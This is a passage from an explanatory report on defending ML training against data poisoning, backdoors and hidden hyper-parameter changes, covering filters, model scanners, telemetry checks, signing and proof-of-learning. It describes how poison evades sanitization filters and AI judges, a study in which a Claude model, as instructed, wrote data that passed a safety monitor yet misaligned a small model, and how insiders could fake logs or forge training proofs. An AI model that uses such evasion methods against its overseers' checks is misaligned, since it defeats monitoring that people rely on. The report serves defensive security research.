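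The developer still needs to know which outputs to trace. Hammoudeh and Lowd reason that an attacker with only a few poisoned examples needs each one to be very influential, so they look for test inputs that an unusual number of training examples strongly influence. If a backdoor has many possible targets, finding one is enough to disable it for nearly all the others. But if none of the inputs the developer examines contains the trigger, there is nothing to trace, so the method is more useful after an incident than as a routine check.

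### Comparing the data with a few verified examples

Many defences rely on a set of examples, often 100 to 1,000, that people have checked and found clean. SAGE, published in October 2026, needs far fewer because it also uses examples confirmed to be poisoned. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, Han and colleagues gave it 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

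1. Train a network on a separate set of photographs so that similar images get similar rows of numbers. This took about 30 minutes.
2. Use the network to measure how similar each unverified image is to each of the 22 verified ones.
3. Compute a weighted vote in which the most similar verified images count most.
4. Remove the image if poison gets at least half of the vote.

For image i, the vote is

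> gᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ × sim(i, j)) × gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ × sim(i, j))

where gⱼ is 1 for verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, sim is the cosine similarity, and τ controls how strongly the closest images dominate.

With τ = 10, an image whose similarity is 0.9 and 0.8 to the two poisoned images and 0.5 to the 20 clean ones scores 0.79, so SAGE removes it. A clean image from the class that the attacker poisoned might have a similarity of 0.6 to both poisoned images, 0.8 to the two clean images of its own class and 0.3 to the other 18. It scores 0.11, so SAGE keeps it. But if all 20 clean images in the verified set came from other classes, each with a similarity of 0.3, the same image would score 0.67 and SAGE would wrongly remove it. This fits the researchers' results, in which SAGE discarded about 200 clean images when the verified set had clean examples from every class, compared with 1,500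 to 2,200 when they picked the clean examples at random.

Against three kinds of attack that use no trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and removed 769 to 995 images in total. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time, though the model lost between 0.3 and 5.1 percentage points of accuracy. The four backdoors in the table above still worked 13% to 46% of the time after SAGE was used. In a test on Tiny ImageNet, a more varied set of photographs, SAGE found only about half the poison. The attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, but the test had only 20 trials, so this was a drop from six successes to two.

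The figure of 22 images also understates the work, because someone has to find two poisoned images first. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of this type of poison. If 1% of the images are poisoned and an inspector recognises 14% of those, the inspector would have to check about 1,430 images on average to find two. After an incident, influence tracing might find them instead. SAGE also assumes that the rest of the poison resembles the confirmed examples, and the researchers have not yet tested it against an attacker who deliberately varies the poison.

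### The base-rate problem

Suppose a dataset contains ten poisoned records per million, and a filter catches all ten but also flags 1% of the clean records. That is 0.01 × 999,990, or about 10,000 clean records, to find ten poisoned ones. Only one flagged record in a thousand is poison. In general, if ε is the poisoning rate, t the share of poison that the filter catches and f its false-alarm rate,

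> share of flagged records that are poison = ε × t / (ε × t + (1 − ε) × f)

For half the flagged records to be poison in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.001%.

SAGE wrongly removed between about 0.55% and 1% of the clean images in CIFAR-10. About half of the images it removed were poisoned, because the poisoning rate was as high as 1%. If only ten images in a million were poisoned, SAGE would remove 5,500 to 10,200 clean images at the same false-alarm rate and find at most ten poisoned ones.

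Whether this matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged records. Reading 10,010 of them at one a minute takes 167 hours. Discarding them removes only 1% of the data, which may be acceptable. Souly and colleagues' largest experiment used training data equivalent to about 155 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. A filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would discard about 1.5 million clean documents. If it also caught 60% of the poisoned ones, 100 would remain, and the attack failed when only that many were used. The main risk is that the filter discards mostly one kind of text, such as text in a minority language.

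Checking a random sample by hand doesn't avoid the problem. Banerjee and Aarne point out that finding poison by sampling gets harder as datasets grow while the amount of poison needed stays small. In the 155-million-document case, someone would have to read nearly 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones.

### Poison that passes the filters

The calculation above optimistically assumes that the filter recognises the poison. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2022) showed that, on simple classification tasks, attackers could beat defences that remove suspicious records before training ("sanitization"). A developer should therefore test a filter against an attacker who knows about it, since a filter that stops older attacks may not stop one designed to evade it.

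*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in language models. Its poisoned examples made a model favour a chosen religion, politician or country. The paper tested 11 defences, including a word-frequency filter and an AI judge that read the examples. These two flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. They also flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean examples, so a flag was almost no evidence that an example was poisoned.

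Telling the judge exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted made little difference. After this filtering, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 66% of answers, compared with 64% when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data. Having another model rewrite every training answer lowered the figure to 44%. Activation clustering and spectral methods also failed, but the researchers applied them to embeddings from a separate text model instead of the poisoned model's activations, so this did not fully test either method.

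Both filters did catch every example of an older backdoor that relied on a conspicuous inserted word. The new attack needed far more poisoned data than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' tests. In most experiments all the training examples were poisoned, and the effect depended on their share of the data, not their number. The danger is therefore greatest when one supplier provides most of a fine-tuning dataset, and mixing in data from other sources should weaken the attack. Questioning the trained model about its preferences exposed the version without a backdoor every time, but also flagged an unpoisoned model 30% of the time. It worked much less well on a version with a backdoor. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining checks on the data with provenance records and audits of the trained model.

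In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested a safety monitor similar to those the company uses on its own training data. They told a Claude model to write data that would pass the monitor and still make a small research model misaligned, and given enough attempts, it succeeded. The test deliberately favoured the attacker by letting it practise against the monitor, and such monitors are only one of the company's defences. The result gives defenders a reason to keep outsiders from repeatedly submitting data to the monitor until something passes. Developers can also test the next monitor on the harmful examples.

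### Will an AI agent notice a poisoned dataset?

AI agents now find and analyse datasets by themselves, so they might notice signs of tampering. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested this in 450 runs using Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They placed a manipulated dataset where the agents could find it, in repositories that outsiders couldn't see. They then asked the agents to research a topic, such as discrimination in hiring or the safety of driverless cars, without asking them to check for poisoning.

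The agents retrieved the poisoned dataset in 84% of runs and flagged the manipulation in 6% (27 runs). In almost half of all runs, the final write-up presented the false findings without a caveat. Prompting the agents for a more critical analysis made the attack less successful but did not improve detection.

The 6% detection rate is for agents that nobody had told to look for poisoning. In a second experiment, the researchers warned the agents about poisoning and had them audit each dataset's provenance. The agents looked for papers that cited the data and signs that other people used it, searched for statistical anomalies, and compared the data with related datasets. Detection rose to 77%, and no run ended with a false conclusion stated without caveats. Simple anomalies, such as impossible values, and disagreement with related datasets best predicted a high-risk rating.

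These agents read the poisoned data while doing research and did not train on it. A developer could still use a similar audit on datasets bought for training, but would first need to know how often it flags clean ones. The poisoned data was also a whole dataset with a misleading description, which gives an auditor more evidence than a few altered records among millions.

### Scanning finished models

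A company that downloads a model often can't inspect the data used to train it. The TrojAI programme, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, concentrated on this case. Over four years, its organisers gave research teams sets of clean and backdoored models and asked them to identify the backdoored ones. The early rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds added models for language tasks, object detection, game-like control tasks, malicious PDF files and network traffic, and finally large language models.

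Weight analysis was one of the teams' two main methods. It looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model on any input. For example, a developer can compute summary statistics for each layer in a collection of known clean and backdoored models, train a classifier on those statistics, and apply it to the suspect model. According to the programme's final report, by Reese and colleagues, weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when such a collection was available. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out.

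Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. In its basic form for image classifiers, a program searches, for every class c, for the smallest change δ that makes the model assign that class to many different images:

> minimise over δ: average loss of the model on (x + δ, c) + λ × size(δ)

It then compares the results across classes. Suppose that for nine classes the smallest such change covers between 62 and 80 pixels, while for the tenth it covers 9. The median is 70.5, and the median absolute deviation, after the usual scaling, is about 7.4. The tenth class is more than eight scaled deviations below the median, so it probably has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues judge this to be arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew, but it takes much more computation than weight analysis.

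Their summary gives no overall detection rate, and the tasks differ too much for a single figure to be very informative. A method that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do substantial new work for each domain. Language models were the hardest domain. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers, and a trigger can also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues describe the older detection methods as obsolete for these models.

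Scanners also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much as they would a deliberate backdoor. Finding a trigger therefore shows that the model is vulnerable, but not that someone tampered with it.

The programme later turned to repairing models, since discarding an expensive one is often impractical. The teams could weaken backdoors, but they couldn't reliably remove them without harming normal performance, and they couldn't be certain that nothing remained. If a developer has the training data and can afford another run, retraining without the suspect records is safer.

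## Which records of a training run reveal a changed hyper-parameter?

Signs of a changed hyper-parameter can appear only in the settings the program used, in measurements from the training run, and in the results. Monitors that compare new data with old can't detect the change, because the data stays the same. If someone halves the spam filter's learning rate, for example, the hashes of the 14,000 training messages still match and their population stability index is zero.

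### Comparing the settings

The cheapest check is to compare a run's settings with the approved ones. Reading the configuration file isn't enough, because a training program usually combines several sources. It starts with the defaults of its software library, replaces some of them with values from the file, and replaces some of those with options from the launch command. The program should therefore save its settings after combining all of these, and a separate program should compare them with the approved list. Here is an invented example:

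| Setting | Approved | Configuration file | Launch command | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | – | – | 0 |
| Messages per small batch | 32 | 32 | – | 32 |
| Small batches per step | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Random seed | 17 | 17 | – | 17 |

Every value in the file is correct, but three of the settings in use are wrong. The weight decay is wrong because it isn't set in the file and a newer version of the library has a different default. The batch size has fallen from 128 to 64, although nobody edited a line called "batch size".

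The record should also include the version of every library. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software. One of its checks compares the installed versions with those the training framework requires, since an outdated library can change the results without an error message.

The program calculates some settings itself. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reproduced a bug that made a popular library miscalculate the total number of training steps, which stopped training early. The settings people had entered were correct, so only comparing the calculated total with the intended one would have exposed the error.

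### The trace each setting leaves

If the record of the settings is incomplete or false, training telemetry may still show the change. Each setting has a different trace:

| Changed setting | Where the change shows |
|---|---|
| Learning rate or its schedule | Size of each update, given the gradients |
| Batch size | Examples read per step; smaller batches also make the gradient vary more from step to step |
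| Number of epochs | Total steps, and how often the program reads each example |
| Weight decay | How fast weights shrink when their gradients are close to zero |
| Momentum | How long one batch's gradient keeps affecting later updates |
| Clipping threshold | Largest gradient after clipping |
| Data-filter threshold | Number of records the filter rejects |
| Random seed | Starting weights and order of examples |

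A log of gradient sizes after clipping can reveal a changed clipping threshold. If the approved threshold is 1 and the log contains a clipped gradient of size 3, the program used a different threshold. If no gradient ever exceeds 1 before clipping, raising the threshold has no effect on training and so leaves no trace in the log.

The learning rate is harder to check, because the size of the gradient barely changes when someone halves the rate. A developer can instead track the typical size of an update relative to the typical size of the weights. If the weights are around 0.02 and the updates around 0.00002, the ratio is 0.1%, and halving the learning rate cuts it to 0.05% at the next step. This sudden drop is easy to see on a graph. But a rate that was wrong from the start produces no drop, and an approved schedule may also lower the rate, so the developer needs to know how large each update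 should have been.

### Recomputing an update

Suppose a run has 10,000 steps and an approved learning rate of 0.001 throughout. An insider halves the rate from step 4,001 to step 6,000 and makes the program keep writing 0.001 in its log. The run uses AdamW, a common optimiser for language models. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, give its update rule, which after the first few steps simplifies to

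> change in θ = −η × (a + λ × θ), where a = m / (√v + ε)

Here θ is one of the model's weights, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The optimiser keeps m, a running average of the gradient, and v, a running average of its square, while ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With λ = 0.1, two weights at step 5,000 might look like this:

| θ before the step | a | Expected change | Actual change |
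|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.00058 | −0.00029 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.00016 | +0.00008 |

Both weights moved half as far as they should have. Solving the two equations, one for each weight, gives η = 0.0005 and λ = 0.1, so someone changed the learning rate and left the weight decay alone. If the insider had instead set the weight decay to zero, the weights would have changed by −0.0005 and +0.0002. One of these changes is smaller than expected and the other is larger, which a change in the learning rate alone could not produce.

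The developer can store a random sample of weights at each step instead of the whole model. For 10,000 weights, the values before and after the step, along with m and v, take up about 160 kilobytes. Checking 20 random steps would give a 99% chance of including at least one of the 2,000 altered steps. If the insider had altered only 100 steps, the chance would be 18%.

Wen and colleagues use the same principle to find bugs. Their system recomputes updates at high numerical precision from the gradients and the intended settings. It also plants a known error in a copy of the data, and the check passes only if it detects that error.

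Numerical precision matters because rounding can erase small weight updates. In one run with a learning rate of 0.000005, the loss looked normal, but 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed kept the same value because the program stored them in a low-precision format.

Long runs often stop and resume from a saved copy, and an insider could use the restart to change something, so restarts need their own check. Wen and colleagues found five restart problems, and in all of them training continued without an error message. In one, a bug prevented the optimiser from restoring its step count, and the loss then differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run. Repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%. Comparing the program's full state before and after the restart revealed all five problems.

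### What the usual alarms miss

Most developers watch the loss, the accuracy and the size of the gradient. Jiang and colleagues tested alarms based on these signals on 20 real errors that had produced no error message. The alarms caught two, and in both the model had stopped learning. A system that checked whether training followed rules about how it should work caught 18, each within one training step.

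One of the 20 errors affected BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. A bug applied gradient clipping on only one of the processors that shared certain layers, so copies of the same weights slowly drifted apart. The bug went unnoticed for 10 days. In the reproduction, a rule that the copies must stay identical exposed it in the third step.

Rules like this wouldn't detect a halved learning rate, because the optimiser still updates every weight in the proper order. Jiang and colleagues explicitly exclude the choice of hyper-parameters from their system's checks.

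Wen and colleagues found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, and 32 of them were silent. At least 16 of the silent ones were in runs that had passed a check for stable training. In one case the program had loaded part of a model incorrectly, and the loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48. It then fell as usual, so the run passed. Comparing the starting loss with a known value would have caught the error.

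*Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026) comes closest to measuring how well telemetry exposes changed settings. The dataset contains 14,227 training runs of 59 small programs from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Jahan inserted a fault, such as a bad learning rate, in 9,845 of the runs. The software recorded 30 measurements after every epoch, and a classifier used them to separate faulty runs from sound ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of run, was 56.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler classifier reached 59.9%.

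After hyper-parameter faults, the median loss returned to normal within about seven epochs. The dataset also includes only faults that measurably changed the model's accuracy, so subtler ones would presumably be harder to find. But a developer who has a list of approved settings, which the classifiers lacked, can compare the learning rates directly instead of inferring a fault from the shape of a curve.

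The faults Jahan studied imitate programmers' mistakes. No published study has measured how often any of these records would reveal a change that someone was trying to hide.

### Comparing results with earlier runs

Sometimes the results are the only sign that something is wrong. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes such a case with SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters. The logs looked fine for two days, but after about 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens, the model was doing worse than its smaller predecessor had at the same point.

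The Hugging Face team had split the model across pairs of processors, and the program gave both halves the same random seed, which made their starting weights too similar. The seed in the configuration file was correct. The team restarted the run and credits the discovery to early tests and saved copies of the older model.

To judge a smaller difference, a developer has to know how much honest runs vary. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a model with 300 million parameters differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data. Their final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0082. With n earlier runs and a standard deviation of s, a new run should raise an alarm if its loss differs from their average by more than

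> t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

For five earlier runs and a 5% false-alarm rate, t is 2.78, so the limit is 2.78 × 0.0082 × 1.095 = 0.025.

In the language model with 85 million parameters described earlier, halving the best learning rate raised the loss by 0.049, and doubling it raised the loss by 0.021. If that model's loss varied as much between seeds, the increase from halving would exceed the alarm limit, but the increase from doubling would fall within the random variation. With 20 earlier runs, the limit falls to 0.018. It can't fall below 0.016 however many earlier runs there are, because the new run has its own random variation. This comparison therefore can't detect an edit that raises the loss by 0.001.

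It's important to leave the suspect run out of the average. If a developer includes it in a group of five and flags any run more than two standard deviations from the group's mean, no run can ever be flagged, because no member of a group of five can be more than 1.79 standard deviations from the mean.

The developer should also compare runs at the same step. In the smallest model that Altenbernd and colleagues trained, the spread between seeds was 0.006 after 1,000 steps and 0.002 after 10,000.

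Test scores vary between runs too. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three otherwise identical models with 3 billion parameters averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tests. By the same formula, a fourth would have to differ from their average by about 1.25 points to be flagged, mainly because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Researchers' usual error bars reflect only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variation between training runs was about twice as large as that uncertainty.

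When repeat runs would take too much compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation among the last few saved copies of the model from a single run as a substitute. This takes much less compute, but it doesn't directly measure how much the results of separate runs differ.

Measures of bias against a group need their own alarm level. Suppose the gap between two groups' error rates was 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percentage points in five runs without tampering. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.6, so an alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at 7.8 points. An insider who found a setting that raised the gap to 7 points would not trigger it.

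Real measures can be at least as noisy. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes and found large differences in measured gender bias. They suspect that unreliable tests caused most of these differences. If so, better tests would help more than extra training runs.

### Innocent causes that look similar

Runs with unchanged settings can also go wrong. van der Wal and colleagues flagged two of 50 runs because their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both had loss spikes (sudden jumps in the loss), though they differed from the other runs of their size only in their seeds. Jiang and colleagues report that the loss exploded 17 times during the training of the language model OPT-175B, and that the developers of BloombergGPT applied weight decay to all the model's parameters by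 mistake. An insider who did this on purpose would leave the same trace.

Bad data, like an excessive learning rate, can make the loss diverge, meaning that it rises and stays high. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, mixed random tokens into training text. With 15% noise and identical settings, two of four runs diverged.

They also told the causes apart by examining attention logits, the raw scores that determine how much a model draws on each earlier word. In setups where some runs diverged, the largest logit exceeded about 4,000 when the learning rate was too high and about 1,800 when the data was noisy. High learning rates also made the weights larger, but extra noise did not. The noisy datasets were 30% to 70% random tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about small amounts of poison.

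Faulty hardware is another innocent cause. Processors sometimes miscalculate without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Altenbernd and colleagues cite reports of such incidents every week or two during the training of Google's Gemini models, and of six during a 54-day training run at Meta. When they flipped bits in a processor's calculations, the loss and the gradient sometimes spiked briefly, and they couldn't tell these spikes from normal training by looking at the curves alone.

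An error that makes the gradient infinite resembles tampering with gradient clipping. Clipping then divides by infinity and sets every gradient to zero, so the optimiser takes a step based only on momentum.

Faulty hardware can also do lasting damage. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained models on defective machines from a cloud provider. Most of the errors were small, but some models ended up with different weights from those trained on healthy machines. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that faults in one part of the attention calculation caused lasting deviations.

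Repeating a suspicious training step can help show whether the cause was faulty hardware or a change to the settings or code. Altenbernd and colleagues repeated a step whenever the size of the updates jumped. This brought the final loss of their smallest model back from 3.61 to the normal 3.50, and the monitoring slowed training by about 1%. Some defective processors repeat the same error, so an investigator should rerun the step on a different machine. If the program's own settings now produce a different update, the hardware is the likely cause. If they produce the same update but the approved settings don't, someone has changed a setting or the code, though not necessarily on purpose.

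*SDCs in the Wild* (2026) reports that ByteDance dealt with 40 hardware incidents by replaying the exact work that had failed. A company that can replay work this way could also use replays to look for changed settings.

### When the insider controls the logs

An insider who controls the training program may also control what it records, as in the alleged doubling of training steps at ByteDance. Someone who breaks into a training system may reach its records too. One of the passwords that Hawkins found in notebooks opened a tracking server, which stores records of training runs.

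An insider can fake the learning rate in a log with one line of code. Faking the weights is harder, because each step has to start where the previous one ended, and the last step has to produce the model that the company receives. But the insider can fake the gradients instead. In plain gradient descent, an update is the learning rate times the gradient. Suppose the insider halves the learning rate but logs the approved one. If the logged gradients are real, recomputing the updates from the log reveals that the weights moved only half as far as they should have. If the insider also halves the gradients in the log, the recomputed updates match the weights and the check passes.

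To catch this, someone other than the insider has to recompute the gradients from the saved weights and the batch of data. The insider also mustn't know in advance which steps and weights the checker will pick, because the program could then process those correctly and alter the rest.

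## Can a training run be proved free of undeclared changes?

Checking a training run afterwards requires records that an insider can't secretly change. Hashes and signatures can show that the data, settings and saved models are still the ones a company approved. Showing that those data and settings produced the finished model takes more work, because someone has to repeat part of the training or check a mathematical proof of it.

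### Hashes and signatures

A file's cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, is usually 256 bits long. Changing one label among the spam filter's 14,000 training messages flips about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash.

The provider can hash every message separately, because one hash for the whole file doesn't show which message changed. It can then build a Merkle tree from these hashes, which hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. For 14,000 messages the tree has 14 levels, so proving that a message belongs to the approved set takes 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

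An insider who can edit both a file and its recorded hash can make them match again. A digital signature prevents this as long as the insider doesn't have the private key. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes Sigstore, a widely used signing system that issues short-lived keys tied to a person's login and records each signature in a log that others can inspect. An insider could still sign a bad file from their own account, but the log would show who signed it.

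A matching hash or a valid signature shows only that the file hasn't changed. Poisoned messages and badly chosen settings will pass if they were already there when the provider signed the file.

### Standards for signing and provenance

A signature made under the Open Source Security Foundation's Model Signing specification covers the hashes of all files in a model's directory. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but checking the signature when a server downloads a model is still a manual step.

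A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates and other files that people often change after the weights have been signed. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs stops the attack. However, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every round of fine-tuning or compression produces a new model to hash and sign, and the largest models exceed a terabyte.

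Other standards record how a file was made. SLSA, a framework for software supply chains, has a format for recording who or what built a program, the instructions and parameters used, the environment variables and the hash of every library. For a training run, such a record could include a launch command that overrides the configuration file's learning rate. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites two standards efforts specific to AI. CycloneDX's bill of materials for machine learning lists a product's models and datasets, and a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force proposes signed records from the training data to the model's output. *Sentry* (2025) applies signing to datasets as well as models and argues for checks at every stage, since attackers can strike at any of them.

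All these records depend on what a person or program declared. If a sabotaged program doubles every training step but reports the approved learning rate, as former colleagues allege happened at ByteDance, the provenance record will contain the approved rate and a valid signature.

### Proof-of-learning

To catch a false declaration, someone can repeat part of the training and compare the results. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed such a check for owners who want to prove that they trained a stolen model, and for companies that pay others to do their training. It works like this:

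1. The trainer saves the weights every k steps. They also record which examples were in each batch, hashes of those examples, and the hyper-parameters at each step.
2. The verifier loads one set of saved weights and repeats the next k steps.
3. The verifier compares the result with the next saved weights and accepts it if the distance between them is below a tolerance δ.

The tolerance δ is necessary because processors round numbers and may add them in a different order each time, so even repeating an honest run rarely gives an exact match. Suppose an update at the declared learning rate has length 1, rounding moves the result by 0.01, and δ is 0.05. If an insider halved the learning rate, the saved weights moved about 0.5 while the verifier's repeat moves 1. The difference of about 0.5 exceeds δ, so the run fails the check. A 3% cut in the learning rate produces a difference of about 0.03,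 which is within δ, so the run passes.

Storing copies of a model throughout training can be expensive. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving it every 100 steps of a 10,000-step run takes 1.4 terabytes.

Jia and colleagues have the verifier repeat only the largest updates in each epoch to save computation, because forged records tend to contain big jumps. This rule is poorly suited to detecting a lowered learning rate, because a lower rate makes the altered updates smaller and therefore less likely to be checked.

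The verifier's rule for choosing which updates to check is also predictable. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) used this to forge records in which the verifier picked only updates they had prepared. A second kind of forgery exploited the fixed tolerance and passed even when the verifier checked every update. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both took far less computation than training a model. Choosing the updates at random would prevent the first kind of forgery but not the second. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove a scheme of this kind secure without a better understanding of how noise affects training.

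A training record that passes a check may still list the wrong data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes "forgeability", the possibility of replacing the recorded examples with different ones that produce almost the same updates.

### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made such substitutions harder by tying the random seed to the data. If H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples and r is a number the trainer picks, the seed is

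> s = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r )

The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example gives a completely different order, so a trainer can't design examples for a particular point in the run. This also blocks the attacks that rearrange batches. But r can take about 4.3 billion values so that honest trainers can run several experiments. An insider could therefore still try 50 seeds and keep the worst model.

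Their second tool relies on a habit of language models, which fit the text they have just seen slightly better than other text. For each saved copy of the model, the verifier computes

> memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the text declared for that segment

The difference should jump just after the model trains on that text. If it doesn't, the trainer probably skipped the text or made up the saved weights. In tests on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, this check exposed invented checkpoints and records that combined two different runs. Checking 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% of the original training computation, not counting any segments that the verifier retrains.

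The test can't reveal extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which text to look for, but retraining a segment can. When Choi and colleagues added GitHub code amounting to 5% of one segment, the weights moved noticeably further than they should have. A segment contained about 490 million tokens, so the added code came to about 25 million. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments totalled 420,000 tokens, nearly 60 times fewer. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses modest additions in a few segments and can't yet detect inserted backdoors. They also warn that a trainer might hide large changes by temporarily using a lower learning rate than the one reported.

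### How many steps to check

Checking steps at random makes the chance of detection easy to calculate. If the verifier checks each step with probability p, and an insider has altered k steps, then

> P(catching at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Altered steps | 1% of steps checked | 5% checked | 20% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
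| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula doesn't include the length of the run. Checking 1% of the steps is as likely to catch at least one of 300 altered steps in a run of a million steps as in a run of 10,000, although the longer run needs 100 times as many checks.

At p = 1%, an insider who halves the learning rate for 2,000 steps is almost certain to be caught. Undeclared poison is harder to catch because it may affect few steps. The chance of catching 250 extra documents is 92% if they fall in 250 different steps, but only 10% if the insider packs them into 10. Bunching them might also weaken the backdoor, however.

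The formula assumes that checking an altered step always reveals the change. If a check reveals it only half the time, for instance because the change is close to the tolerance, the chance of catching a run with 300 altered steps falls from 95% to 78%. The formula also assumes that the insider gets only one attempt. A run with 300 altered steps passes about one time in 20, so an insider who could secretly discard failed runs would need about 20 attempts on average.

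### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine random checks with a signed record of every update so that researchers can show they trained a model on the data they declared. They built the system because so many machine-learning papers make claims that are too expensive for reviewers to reproduce.

Before training, the trainer declares an update rule, which is the compiled program that turns the current weights, optimiser state and batch into the next weights and optimiser state. An attesting program on the trainer's machine then does the following at each step:

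1. It records short fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser state, along with a hash of the batch.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
3. It computes a random number from these records and a secret, and uses the number to decide whether to check the step. In the main tests it checked 1% of steps.
4. For a step it has chosen, it restores the earlier state, runs the declared rule, and compares the result with what the training program produced.
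5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous record, and discards the signing key.

The steps to be checked are chosen only after the update, so the trainer can't behave honestly on those steps alone. Each record contains a hash of the one before, so removing or rewriting a step breaks the chain. The hash of each batch also covers tampering that leaves the stored files intact, such as loading code that flips labels before they reach the model. A verifier who has the approved data can see that the batch doesn't match it.

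Saving all the weights at each step would take too long, so the fingerprint is a small set of weighted sums of them. If one row of a weight matrix has 1,000 numbers and the fingerprint includes 10 weighted sums of them, almost any change to the row alters at least one sum. A change that leaves all 10 sums the same must alter at least 11 of the numbers.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the 2.02-billion-parameter model, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory, so a ten-day run would take at most 11.9 days. Its training was split across two processors, and much of the extra copying can happen while they exchange data. The system slows training more when the copying and the data exchange can't overlap.

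When the researchers added, removed or replaced training text, the detection rates closely matched their calculations, and the system almost always caught changes in the amounts typical of effective poisoning. However, they spread the changes evenly through the run, which is the easiest pattern for random checks to catch. An attacker who changes only ten steps would escape detection about nine times in ten.

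The formal guarantee is weaker than 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for changes that the fingerprint misses, because the program checks a step by comparing the fingerprints, the whole optimiser state and only one randomly chosen weight. If someone alters 1% of the weights without affecting the fingerprint or the optimiser state, each altered step has only a 0.01% chance of detection when p = 1%. A changed learning rate would normally alter nearly all the weights and show up in the fingerprint. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a finished 100-million-parameter model without changing its fingerprint, but the fingerprint exposed every attempt they report.

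The greatest weakness is the attesting program, because it runs on a machine that the trainer controls completely. Liu and Sharma disguise its code to protect the secrets inside, and assume that the trainer can't imitate, extract or modify it. They call this an engineering assumption. Their protection against changes to the surrounding Python code is also only "best-effort". A skilled insider with administrator rights and several months might get past both, and the experiments didn't test whether one could. Replacing the disguised program with a cryptographic proof would remove the assumption but take much more computation.

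The system's guarantees don't cover the starting weights either. If a company fine-tunes a downloaded model that already has a backdoor, every record will still be correct.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation followed stated rules without revealing the private data it used. A cloud service could use one to prove that it trained a model with the agreed data and settings, while keeping the weights secret. The verifier doesn't need to have the same hardware as the trainer or trust a program on the trainer's machine. In the scheme from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails if the trainer changes a hyper-parameter, swaps in an unapproved example or reorders the updates.

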